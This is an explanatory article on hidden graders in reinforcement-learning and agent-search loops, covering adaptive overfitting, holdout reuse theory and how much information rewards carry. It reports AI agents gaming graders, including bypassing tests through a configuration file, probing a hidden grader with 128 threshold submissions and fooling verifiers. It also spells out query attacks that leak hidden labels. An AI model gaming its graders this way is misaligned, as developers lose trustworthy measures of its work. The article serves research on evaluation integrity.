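# Hidden graders queried inside reinforcement-learning and agent search loops

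## Hidden graders and the two ways their scores mislead

In machine learning, a grader is anything that turns work into a score or verdict, such as a suite of software tests, a set of labelled examples with an accuracy metric, a program that checks proofs, or a language model instructed to judge. A grader is hidden if the system it scores can submit work and receive a result but cannot read the tests, labels or instructions used to produce that result.

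Developers hide graders because a model that can see the answers can score full marks without learning to solve the problems, and language models do try this. *X-Coder* (2026), a project on training models for competitive programming, reports programs that contained memorised sample answers in place of a method, and nearly all of them failed the hidden tests. However, AI developers now place hidden graders inside automatic loops that query them thousands or millions of times, and each result can reveal a little of what is hidden.

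There are two such loops. Reinforcement learning changes the model. Agent search leaves the model alone and changes a piece of work.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader returns a reward, and training updates the model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. One attempt with its reward is called an episode. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way. At each training step, the model received 32 questions in fields such as mathematics and programming and wrote 16 answers to each. The grader compared final answers to mathematics questions with the known answers, and it could run code written for programming questions against predefined test cases.

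The training algorithm then compared the 16 answers to a question by taking each answer's reward, subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers are right and earn 1, while twelve are wrong and earn 0 (leaving aside a separate reward for correct formatting). The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the result is about +1.7 for each right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. The update makes the text of the right answers more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. The reward affects the model only by changing its weights and is never part of its input, so the word "optimiser", meaning whatever acts to raise the score, has to cover both the training algorithm and the model.

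Models that work as agents, running commands and editing files over many turns, go through the same loop with more infrastructure. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trains coding agents. The agent repairs a software project inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). When it stops, the training system extracts its changes, applies them in a separate sandbox and runs the tests there. The system leaves out changes to test-configuration files because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests.

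Developers vary in how much of the grader they hide. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of training with unreliable rewards, each programming problem came with a description, some worked examples and a mixture of public and hidden tests. When no test can determine how good the work is, a judge model may score it against a rubric, a list of criteria, as in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The developer can then hide the rubric and the judge's instructions, but not the scores, because the optimiser has nothing to optimise without them.

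### The agent-search loop

In agent search, an agent repeatedly edits a solution, submits it and reads the score. The score arrives as text that the agent can reason about, often alongside other feedback. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), for example, an external evaluator adds timing and failure information to each score, and the next agent reads all of it before making a proposal.

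Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, ran a loop of this kind at Anthropic. Nine agents built on Claude worked on the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. The researchers removed every label from the agents' sandboxes. An agent sent its predictions to a remote service, which compared them with the true labels and returned a score, where 0 meant no improvement over the weak teacher and 1 meant parity with a strong model trained on true labels. An agent might get 0.40, change how its method weights doubtful examples, get 0.43 and keep the change. Agents could submit an unlimited number of times, and Wen and colleagues concede that this made their test set "essentially" a validation set, meaning data used to tune a method rather than to judge it.

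### Queries, transcripts and adaptivity

A query is one submission to the grader and the answer it returns. The transcript is the full sequence of answers the optimiser has received. Queries are adaptive when the optimiser chooses them based on earlier answers.

Unlike ordinary testing, these loops are adaptive, meaning that earlier scores shape what is tested next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses the holdout set, the data an analyst keeps aside to check a finished model, to explain why this matters. A score on the holdout is a fair estimate of accuracy because the analyst built the model without it. If the analyst writes down a hundred models in advance, tests them all and reports the best score, that score is biased upward, but standard corrections can account for the number of models tested. Those corrections fail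 once the result for one model shapes the design of the next, because the later models then depend on the holdout's earlier scores and the holdout is no longer an independent check on them. In agent search, every edit after the first score is adaptive, and in reinforcement learning, so is every training step after the first update.

A fair range for the number of grader queries is tens of thousands to millions in reinforcement learning and tens to thousands in agent search. R1-Zero's 512 graded answers per step come to about 5.3 million over 10,400 steps. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) estimates 199,662 calls to a proof-checking program in one run. Agent search is slower because each query may involve training a model or running a simulation. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an agent running one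 heavy machine-learning experiment at a time evaluates roughly 1 to 20 candidates a day. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examines systems that create new programs from earlier high scorers, and a typical run there produces about 100 programs. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) lists one system capped at 15 simulation runs and another, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, that draws thousands of samples from its models.

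These totals need careful reading because a training run spreads its queries over many tasks. R1-Zero went through its questions about 1.6 times, or some 200,000 questions with around 26 graded answers each. The Amazon runs were far more concentrated, averaging about 26,000 sandboxes per run, with each run using between 24 and 88 task images (the software environments that come with the tasks). Each attempt takes one sandbox for the work and another for the grading, so the tests for a single task would have run some hundreds of times. An agent search usually sends all its queries to one hidden set.

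### Two programs with perfect scores

A high score can mislead in two ways, and a made-up coding task shows both. The task is to decide whether a list of up to a million integers contains two that add up to zero. The hidden grader runs 100 tests and returns the percentage passed. Each test uses a randomly generated list of at most 50 numbers, and the correct answer is "yes" for half the lists and "no" for the other half.

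One agent submits a lookup program that doesn't try to solve the question. It computes a checksum of the list, uses it to assign the list to one of 10,000 bins, and prints the answer stored for that bin. At the start every bin holds "no", and the score is 50%. The agent then changes one bin at a time to "yes" and resubmits. If the score rises by a point, a test list with the answer "yes" must have landed in that bin, and the agent keeps the change. If the score falls, the agent reverses it. Usually the score doesn't change, because most bins contain no test list. After 10,000 submissions the program has memorised the answers to tests the agent never saw, and it passes all 100 of them (barring the odd pair of lists that share a bin).

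Another agent submits a program that compares every pair and answers correctly if the list has no more than 1,000 numbers, but prints "no" if the list is longer. It also passes all 100 tests, since none contains a longer list. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of behaviour, records a similar program that uses brute force on small inputs and returns a fixed 0 on large ones.

Suppose that the same generator draws 100 new tests, that 40% of the lists real users send are longer than 1,000 numbers, and that "yes" and "no" are equally common at every length.

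| Program | The 100 hidden tests | 100 fresh tests, same generator | Lists from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup program | 100% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Short-list program | 100% | 100% | about 80% |

The lookup program is an example of sample overfitting, in which a high score comes from accidents of the finite hidden sample and would vanish on a fresh one. The short-list program scores well because of a grader flaw, a systematic error that rewards bad work and persists on fresh samples. More tests from the same generator would not expose this flaw, so the generator has to be changed to produce long lists. However, *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) warns that inputs that are too large can make correct programs run out of time and fail.

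Akhbari calls the distance between the score a system optimises and the true quality of its work the proxy-quality gap. The two failures divide that gap between them. Call the average score on endless fresh tests from the same generator the fresh score. Then:

score − quality = (score − fresh score) + (fresh score − quality)

The first bracket is sample overfitting and the second is the grader flaw. The lookup program's 50-point gap is 50 + 0, and the short-list program's 20-point gap is 0 + 20. In real work both brackets can be nonzero, and the score alone is not enough to determine the split.

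In practice, sample overfitting is usually less blatant than a table of memorised answers. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) documents an agent that built legitimate classifiers, but whose script submitted one decision threshold after another to the hidden grader and kept whichever gave the highest accuracy on the hidden test data. The log contains 128 calls, and one of the thresholds the agent settled on was 0.99992. Wen and colleagues saw both failures in a single project. Some of their agents trained a method with many random seeds and kept the seed that happened to score best, which is sample overfitting. On the mathematics data, an agent noticed that the most frequent answer to a question was often correct. That pattern also holds on fresh questions, so exploiting it would still raise the score on a fresh test set, even though it has nothing to do with learning from a weak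 teacher.

Both failures are systematic. A judge model that occasionally errs at random will reward a bad answer on one attempt and reject it on the next, and over a long run these errors largely cancel. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that weak test suites instead accept the same wrong program every time it appears. Zhang's example is MBPP, a widely used set of Python exercises with about three tests per task, for which a later project generated about 105 per task. A wrong program that passes only three tests could fit either definition. If it passes because those three inputs happened to suit it, three new ones might catch it, and the failure belongs to the sample. If the test writer would never have thought of an input that breaks it, the failure belongs to the grader. As long as the suite stays fixed, the program earns the same reward during training in both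 cases.

Whether a misleading score reflects memorisation or a grader flaw can also depend on what gets redrawn. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles about trains that asked for a rule such as "eastbound trains carry a red car". Some models instead listed the trains, with train 0 eastbound and train 1 westbound. A checker that looks only at whether the given trains get the right labels accepts this list. The list fails once the trains are renamed, which looks like memorisation, but a model with this habit will also list the trains in the next puzzle, and the same checker will accept that list too. Reinforcement learning trains habits, so the fresh sample that matters is one of new tasks and their tests, and by that standard listing the trains exploits a grader flaw.

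An exploit is a behaviour that gains score through a grader flaw, and reward hacking is the use of exploits. Much of the literature uses looser definitions. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) defines a hack as an incorrect response that the grader accepts, and describes the signature of reward hacking as reward that rises while correctness falls. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) uses the term "false positive" for wrong code that passes every test. Both descriptions fit the lookup program and the short-list program equally well, so they don't show which remedy applies. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, applies the term "reward hacking" to several mechanisms, from gaming a test suite to tampering with the environment the tests run in, and advises against pooling them into one rate. None of these definitions requires a model to intend anything. NIST, the US standards institute,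 published guidance on cheating in AI evaluations in November 2025 that judges a solution by whether it violates the evaluator's intent.

A developer who distrusts the scores from such a loop can limit what the grader reveals by having it return pass or fail instead of a percentage, respond only when a submission beats the best so far, or accept fewer submissions. The developer can also keep a second set of tests, or a second grader, out of the loop. Limiting what the grader reveals can prevent a failure like the lookup program, which took 10,000 answers to build, but not one like the short-list program, which passes on its first submission.

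## How adaptive queries use up a hidden test set

The lookup program took 10,000 submissions to build because most of them left the score unchanged. An optimiser learns much faster if every submission includes a guess for every hidden item. Blum and Hardt (2015) describe one such method, the boosting attack, in *The Ladder*. It climbs the leaderboard of a machine-learning competition without any knowledge of the problem.

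### Climbing a leaderboard with coin tosses

Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, publishes the test questions but withholds the labels. Participants submit a list of labels, and a public leaderboard shows how well the list does on a hidden part of the test set. Blum and Hardt simulated a competition with 12,000 yes/no labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The attacker does the following:

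1. Submit k lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each label, take the majority vote of the kept lists, and submit the result.

A list of coin tosses gets about half of the 4,000 hidden labels right, but rarely exactly half. The typical deviation is 0.8 points, and the lists on the upper side average 50.6%. A kept list is therefore right about any given hidden label with probability 0.506 instead of 0.5. One such list is almost worthless. In a vote among hundreds of them, though, the errors partly cancel while the small advantage adds up. A normal approximation gives these expected results:

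| Random lists submitted | Combined list, 4,000 hidden labels | Combined list, other 8,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.6% | 50% |
| 200 | 55.0% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 61.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 81.4% | 50% |

The other 8,000 labels did not affect which lists the attacker kept, so the vote is still right on only about half of them. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, too, the public score keeps improving while the error on the remaining labels stays close to one half. They also prove that the false gain grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), where n is the number of hidden labels, as long as the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n. For 4,000 labels, 1/√n is 1.6 percentage points, so rounding scores to whole percentages would not stop the attack.

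The combined list has a fresh score of 50%, so any part of its score above that is sample overfitting. The guarantees in the rest of this section concern the gap between the score and the fresh score, and don't cover grader flaws.

The attack needs very little adaptivity, because the attacker can write all k random lists before seeing a single score and only the final submission depends on the scores. The attack can also start from existing submissions instead of random lists. *The Leaderboard Problem* takes two submissions, mixes them at random label by label, keeps the mixtures that beat the pair's average score and combines those by vote. It tests this on a mock-up of the Heritage Health Prize, a Kaggle competition about hospital stays in which 30% of 70,943 hidden values set the public score. The mock-up's values come from a simple probability model because the real ones were not public.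 An agent search that recombines its own high scorers and keeps the best results works in much the same way, whatever its developer intended.

### How many queries a sample supports

Measuring a model's accuracy on a hidden set is a statistical query. The optimiser submits a yes/no property of a data item, such as "this model labels the item correctly". The grader then estimates how common that property is in a population, using only n items drawn from it. The estimate counts as accurate if it is within some tolerance, say 5 percentage points, of the population figure.

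Suppose first that the optimiser writes down all k queries before the grader draws its sample. The grader can then simply report percentages on its n items. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent results strays from its expected value, limits the chance that one answer is off by more than ε to 2·exp(−2ε²n). Adding up this chance over all the queries, a step known as a union bound, gives at most

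2k · exp(−2ε²n)

The exponential shrinks so fast that k can reach about 12 million with 4,000 items, a tolerance of 5 points and a 5% risk of any bad answer. The boosting attack needs only about 200 queries to produce a 5-point error on the same 4,000 items.

As long as the attack's false gain is small, it is roughly 0.225·√(k/n) after k random submissions to a hidden set of n examples. A 5-point error therefore takes about n/20 submissions, and doubling the hidden set only doubles the number needed. According to *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017), a grader that returns exact percentages to an adaptive optimiser has, in the worst case, no better guarantee than if it had split the sample into k pieces and used a fresh piece for each query. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, trace this linear limit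 to an older privacy result. An attacker who asks on the order of n counting questions can reconstruct nearly the whole data set, and can then easily find a question on which the sample and the population disagree.

Adding random noise to the answers raises the limit from about n queries to about n². The attack relies on deviations of 0.8 points. If the grader adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 points to every score, a list that appears to beat 50% usually does so because of the noise. The attacker can still average out the noise, but producing the same 5-point error now takes about 8,000 submissions instead of 200. If the hidden set doubles to 8,000 labels, it takes about 32,000 instead of 400. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) reports a similar effect in simulation, where noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n (4.7 points for 4,000 labels) mostly neutralised a majority-vote attack.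 The noise also hinders honest users, because an agent whose edit raised its true score by 3 points could not detect the improvement from one noisy answer.

That calculation covers only one attack, so Dwork and colleagues use differential privacy to cover every possible optimiser. A randomised procedure is differentially private if changing any single data item barely changes the probability of any output. Anything the optimiser computes from private answers, including its next submission, is also private. A submission that barely depends on any single hidden item can't be tuned to the accidents of the sample, so its score on the hidden set must be close to its score on fresh data. Their noise-adding method needs a sample that grows as √k, times a logarithmic factor, so the number of queries can grow roughly as n². *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues,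 2015) extended results of this type from simple averages to broader families of questions.

Dwork and colleagues also have a method that answers exponentially many adaptive queries, but its running time is proportional to the number of data items that could exist, which is about 10³⁰ for items with 100 yes/no attributes. Another of their methods is efficient, and the sample it requires grows with the number of rounds of adaptivity multiplied by the logarithm of the number of queries. In reinforcement learning, for example, all the answers that the grader returns between two updates of the model belong to one round. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) concludes that noise suits an analysis with many rounds, while splitting the data or using a reusable holdout suits one with few.

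### Limits on any method

Better methods cannot push the number of queries much past n² in general. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no computationally efficient method can accurately answer n^(3+o(1)) adaptive queries, which is slightly more than n³. The proof constructs an attacker who recovers the hidden items one at a time. The attacker's queries come from a fingerprinting code, a tool invented to trace which customers leaked a watermarked film. As long as the grader answers accurately, about n² queries expose one hidden item. The attacker leaves that item out of all later queries and starts again. Once only a few unexposed items remain, the grader is in effect working from a tiny sample, and the attacker can easily find a query it gets badly wrong.

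Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, reduced the number of queries to the order of n² by using a code that traces all the items in one continuing exchange. This matches what the noise-adding methods achieve, apart from logarithmic factors.

Both proofs depend on assumptions that matter for applying them:

- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, and most of cryptography relies on them. The attacker uses encryption to hide what each query asks about items outside the sample.
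- The data have enough attributes that the number of possible items outgrows every polynomial in n. With fewer, the sample would resemble the population so closely that any query would be safe.
- The attacker knows the population from which the items came, and lacks only the knowledge of which items the grader drew.

When the data has on the order of n² attributes, Steinke and Ullman's limit holds even for a grader with unlimited computing time and doesn't need the cryptographic assumption. The third assumption is the furthest from practice. An agent tuning a classifier doesn't know the population and isn't trying to reconstruct the hidden set, so these results describe the worst case for a grader.

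Improving accuracy also takes more test items when queries are adaptive. *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (Lyu and Talwar, 2024) shows that, for methods that are accurate on both the sample and the population, the required sample grows at least as the inverse cube of the tolerated error. Halving the error therefore takes at least eight times as many items, compared with four times as many when queries are fixed in advance.

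### Thresholdout, a holdout set with a budget

An analyst who checks a model on a holdout set often needs only a warning when the training result is misleading. Dwork and colleagues (2015) built an algorithm called Thresholdout on this idea. It uses a training set, which the analyst can see, and a holdout set, which only the algorithm can see. Whoever runs it chooses a threshold T, an amount of noise and a budget B. For each query, Thresholdout does the following:

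1. It computes the average on the training set and the average on the holdout set.
2. It compares the gap between them with T plus a little random noise.
3. If the gap is below that, it returns the training average.
4. If the gap is above it, it returns the holdout average with noise added, draws new noise for the threshold and subtracts one from B.
5. When B reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose T is 4 points. If a model gets 81% on the training set and 79% on the holdout, the answer will almost always be 81%. The analyst could have computed that figure without the holdout, so they learn only that the two sets agree. If another model gets 92% on the training set and 80% on the holdout, the answer might be 80.6%, and the budget falls by one.

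The theorem behind it starts from a tolerance τ, a failure probability β and a maximum number of queries m. T is 3τ/4 and the noise rate is τ/(96·ln(4m/β)). A query counts as overfitted if its training average is more than τ/2 away from the population value. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is then within τ of the population value for as long as fewer than B queries have been overfitted, provided that

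n ≥ C · (ln(m/β)/τ²) · min{B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

where C is a constant. The total number of queries m appears only inside logarithms, so it can be exponential in n. The budget is what costs data, and B has to stay somewhat below n². Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, puts it more simply: the permitted number of uses grows roughly as the square of the size of the holdout.

The constants are very large. For a tolerance of 5 points, 1,000 queries and a 5% chance of failure, the simpler of the paper's two explicit bounds comes to about 7 million holdout items per unit of budget. Dwork and colleagues say they don't intend the settings in the proof to be used directly, and their own experiment used far less data.

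That experiment had 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items, each with 10,000 attributes of pure noise and a random label. The simulated analyst followed a common recipe, keeping the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets and by at least one standard deviation. It then built a classifier from the votes of the 500 with the strongest training correlations. This is close to the boosting attack, with attributes in place of random lists, but analysts who follow the recipe wouldn't think of it as an attack. The accuracy measured on an ordinary holdout was over 63%, while the true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout and T at 4 points, the reported accuracy was off by no more than about 4 points. In a second run, 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout.

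Thresholdout needs far fewer holdout items for an analyst whose training results mostly hold up than for an optimiser that keeps overfitting. Suppose a coding agent can run some public tests, which serve as the training set. The agent keeps whatever raises its public score, so the search normally produces gaps between public and hidden results. Each large gap uses up one unit of the algorithm's budget. If one submission in five has such a gap, 1,000 submissions use up 200 units, which requires about 1.4 billion holdout items with the proof's constants. The algorithm also needs a visible counterpart to the hidden set. Wen and colleagues' agents had no true labels, so the algorithm would have had no training average to return, and every informative answer would have had to come from the hidden labels.

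### Counting the possible transcripts

Another guarantee needs neither noise nor a second data set. It comes from counting the answers the optimiser could have received.

Let the grader return one bit per query, such as pass or fail. After k queries, the transcript is one of at most 2^k strings. Now hold everything else about the optimiser constant, including its code, its training data and its random seeds. The final submission then depends on the hidden set only through the transcript. In principle, someone could run the optimiser on every possible string of answers before the grader drew its sample, and write down all the submissions it might end with. That list has at most 2^k entries. However adaptive the search is, it can only pick an entry from a list fixed in advance, and the earlier bound for fixed queries applies with 2^k in place of k. The chance that any entry has a score more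 than ε away from its fresh score is at most

2 · 2^k · exp(−2ε²n)

Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for n gives

n = (k · ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²)

For an error of 5 points, 2ε² is 0.005, so each one-bit answer requires ln 2 / 0.005, or about 139, more hidden items. At 95% confidence, the term ln(2/δ) adds about 740 items regardless of the number of answers. The two middle columns below omit this term. The last column gives the hidden-set size below which the boosting attack would create an error of 5 points.

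| Queries | Guarantee, fixed in advance | Guarantee, adaptive with one-bit answers | Boosting attack succeeds below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 780 items | 6,900 items | 1,000 items |
| 500 | 1,240 items | 69,000 items | 10,000 items |
| 1,000,000 | 2,760 items | 139 million items | 20 million items |

The attack belongs in the same table because it also uses only one bit of each answer, whether the score reached 50%. It succeeds whenever there are fewer than about 20 hidden items per query, while the guarantee requires 139. The counting argument may therefore overestimate the number of items needed by a factor of seven at most, and even with a sharper proof, an ordinary test set would be too small for a million adaptive queries. More detailed answers increase the number of items the guarantee requires. A percentage on 100 tests can take 101 values, which raises the requirement to about 920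 items per query.

The number of bits needed to single out one entry from such a list is called its description length. Dwork and colleagues (2015) proved a general form of the theorem. If each fixed outcome goes wrong with probability at most β, then an outcome chosen from M possibilities after looking at the data goes wrong with probability at most M·β. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, restate the theorem for research agents. With M possible descriptions, the gap between score and fresh score is at most √(ln(2M/δ)/(2n)). *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses the same kind of count for agents that rewrite themselves. Its method tells the agent only whether each change was accepted, and divides the permitted error among all possible histories of decisions.

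### Why people overfitted less than the theory allows

A hidden set of 4,000 items covers only about 29 one-bit answers at a tolerance of 5 points, even when the confidence term is left out. The guarantee no longer holds at the thirtieth answer, but that does not mean overfitting has occurred. The bound assumes that every possible transcript leads to a different submission, any of which might score well on the sample by chance. An optimiser that ignored the answers would produce a transcript of the same length without overfitting to the hidden set.

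Past experience in machine learning suggests that reused test sets hold up much better in practice than in the worst case. In 2014, Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle as clear evidence that repeated use of a test set leads to overfitting, because public scores there frequently failed to hold up on the final test. But *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, later compared public with final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Recht and colleagues (2019) tested existing models on newly collected test sets, including one for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had reused for years. Bertran and colleagues summarise this work as showing that progress on the old benchmarks largely carried over to fresh data.

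Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle competition on predicting the quality of photographs. Its 3,600 public labels would be enough for about 26 one-bit answers, yet Kaggle returned detailed scores for 1,785 submissions. The differences between public and private results were still within ordinary statistical variation. This result slightly overstates how much reuse the labels can withstand, because the submissions came from 200 teams, about nine each. Teams could see one another's scores on the leaderboard, but no single optimiser was working from all 1,785 scores.

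One proposed reason that reusing a test set causes less overfitting than expected is that models resemble one another (Mania and colleagues, 2019). If two models make nearly the same mistakes, their scores rise and fall together on any sample, so testing the second adds little chance of getting a high score by luck. Blum and Hardt found that the best entries in the photograph competition failed on roughly the same items.

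The number of possible answers also affects how much repeated queries can inflate a score. With two classes, the worst-case false gain is of the order of √(k/n). In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove an upper limit for m classes of roughly √(k/(mn)) or k/n, whichever is larger, leaving out logarithmic factors. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the first expression is about 32 times smaller than in the two-class case. A random guess among 1,000 options is rarely right, so its score reveals little about any particular label. Coding tests that expect a specific number or string should benefit in the same way, but tests with yes/no answers, like those the lookup program memorised, would not.

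A third explanation, developed by Zrnic and Hardt (2019), is that human analysts don't work like the boosting attack, which stores every earlier answer and combines hundreds of them with equal weight. Blum and Hardt note that an analyst who uses the hidden set only to check whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best is in effect following their ladder mechanism, which releases new information only when there is an improvement.

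Bertran and colleagues' explanation, which can be tested on AI agents, is that successful methods are short to describe even when the search for them was long. In one experiment, an agent built on Claude developed a small language model with about 30 non-default settings while querying a validation set. A second agent summarized the approach, and fresh agents tried to reproduce the result from only that summary and the training data. A summary of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) was enough to match the original, but performance fell sharply at 8 tokens. Since the fresh agents never used the validation set, information from it could reach them only through those few tokens. The resulting guarantee applies to the reproduced model, not the original, but a successful reproduction suggests that the original owed little to chance features of the validation set.

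All of this evidence concerns sample overfitting. The abstract of *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) mentions the criticism that researchers build models that exploit artifacts in the data. Artifacts that recur in newly collected data are grader flaws, and none of these comparisons would have detected them.

The explanations based on habit are also the least certain to hold for automated optimisers. The agent that used 128 calls to submit decision thresholds to a hidden grader was not behaving like a restricted analyst. Bertran and colleagues deliberately produced such behaviour by giving their agents access to the validation data and telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints (versions of the model saved when the validation score had improved), the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on separate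 holdout data. When fresh agents worked from short summaries of those models, the extra gains disappeared.

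## How much a reinforcement-learning run learns from its rewards

Bertran and colleagues' agents could read each validation score and reason about it, but rewards in reinforcement learning affect a model only through changes to its weights. Training algorithms usually compute those changes with a policy gradient, whose formula limits how much information the model can get from the grader in each episode.

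### One number per episode

For a single episode, the update is

change in weights ∝ A · ∇ log p(text)

Here p(text) is the probability the model gave to the text it wrote, and ∇ log p(text) is the direction to move the weights to make that text more probable. A is the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline such as the group's average reward.

The gradient can have billions of entries, but the training code could compute it before the grader runs, so only A depends on the grader. *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, uses this to prove that, given the current model and the history of the run, the update contains no more information about the reward function than A does. Multiplying A by a known vector adds no information. If A can take B different values, each episode can provide at most log₂ B bits of that information.

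For a pass/fail reward, the limit also depends on the pass rate p. The average information in one reward is at most

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 1%, a pass gives 6.6 bits of information and a failure gives about 0.014 bits, for an average of 0.08 bits per episode.

| Pass rate | Most information per episode | Groups of 16 with identical rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | under 0.01% |
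| 25% | 0.81 bits | 1% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 19% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 98% |

The last column matters for GRPO, the algorithm that trained R1-Zero by comparing answers within a group. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, for some variants of GRPO, the largest possible gradient is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This standard deviation also peaks when half the answers pass.

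Even H(p) can overstate how much an episode reveals about the hidden tests. A program that doesn't compile will fail whatever the tests contain, so its failure carries no information about them.

More detailed rewards raise the limit on how much information an episode can carry. If a judge model checks ten yes/no criteria and the training algorithm receives all ten marks, the limit is 10 bits. If the algorithm receives only the number of criteria met, there are 11 possible rewards and the limit is about 3.5 bits. Process rewards mark the intermediate steps of a solution, so 50 steps marked right or wrong allow up to 50 bits. In practice the marks are correlated and some are nearly always positive, which lowers the total. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) says that a 32-bit number as a reward would allow 32 bits in theory,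 but that a model is unlikely to extract more than a few useful ones.

Some algorithms also train a second network, called a critic, to estimate how promising each intermediate step is, which gives every token its own advantage. But a critic trained only on earlier rewards adds no information about the grader.

### Counting the bits in a whole run

Thinking Machines trained models on about 10,000 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, with 32 samples per problem. At one bit per sample, the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. By the same count, R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes supplied at most 5.3 million bits.

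The company used these figures to predict how small the trainable part of a model could be. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each weight matrix W and trains an addition to it:

W′ = W + γBA

B and A are thin matrices and γ is a constant. At rank 1, the smallest setting, B is a single column and A is a single row. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, compared with 8 billion in the model itself. On MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rank-1 adapters performed as well at their peak as training all the model's parameters. In a larger experiment with a Qwen model, the learning curves were almost identical at every rank tested.

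This result shows that 3 million parameters can hold whatever useful change these runs made, but it doesn't measure how much information the runs took in. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) reports that adapters can store at least 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, this one would have room for about 6 million bits, nearly 20 times the 320,000 available, so rank 1 would have been enough even if the one-bit figure were ten times too low.

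In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller update, with only 13 parameters. Fixed random matrices spread these parameters across the model's layers. The whole update took 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Training used 7,500 GSM8K problems, with four samples per problem and three passes, for 90,000 episodes. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given solutions, reached only 83% with the same 13 parameters.

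The final update held at most 208 bits, although the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. Llama models improved much less from updates this small, and the Qwen models' pretraining data may have included similar problems. When a tiny adapter works, that is evidence that the task required little new information, but all the tasks tested were mathematical, and others may require more.

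### Disputes over the one-bit figure

According to Thinking Machines, reinforcement learning provides one bit of information per episode, while in supervised learning the information grows with the number of tokens. For episodes of several thousand tokens, that makes reinforcement learning about 1,000 times less informative per token. The Oxford Martin essay estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than one bit per 10,000 tokens for long chains of reasoning and less than one bit per million tokens for the longest agent tasks, compared with about 3 bits per token late in pretraining.

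This comparison counts many bits that have nothing to do with correctness. Suppose a model solves a problem on one attempt in eight. Picking a correct solution from the model's own attempts to train on conveys log₂ 8, or 3 bits, about which attempts are correct, whether the solution is 100 tokens long or 10,000. Morris and colleagues argue similarly that a demonstration doesn't mark which of its features matter, so supervised training has to store useful structure and incidental wording together. A reward has fewer bits, but they all concern success. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also accepts that some information is far more valuable than other information, and that arguments from bit counts may be much weaker than they first seem.

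Thinking Machines limits the claim to policy-gradient methods. An algorithm that also trained the model to predict what it observes could learn much more from the same episode. One bit is also a maximum, and a model that never earns a reward learns nothing.

For mathematics problems with a single right answer, one bit per episode overestimates how much the rewards can reveal. Across 32 attempts at a problem, the rewards show only which attempt was the first to be correct, or that none was. Every later reward follows from that, because a later attempt is correct only if it gives the same answer. The 33 possible outcomes amount to about 5 bits per problem instead of 32, and about 50,000 bits for the whole MATH run. This lower estimate doesn't apply to programming, where many different programs can pass the same tests.

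### From bits to hidden items

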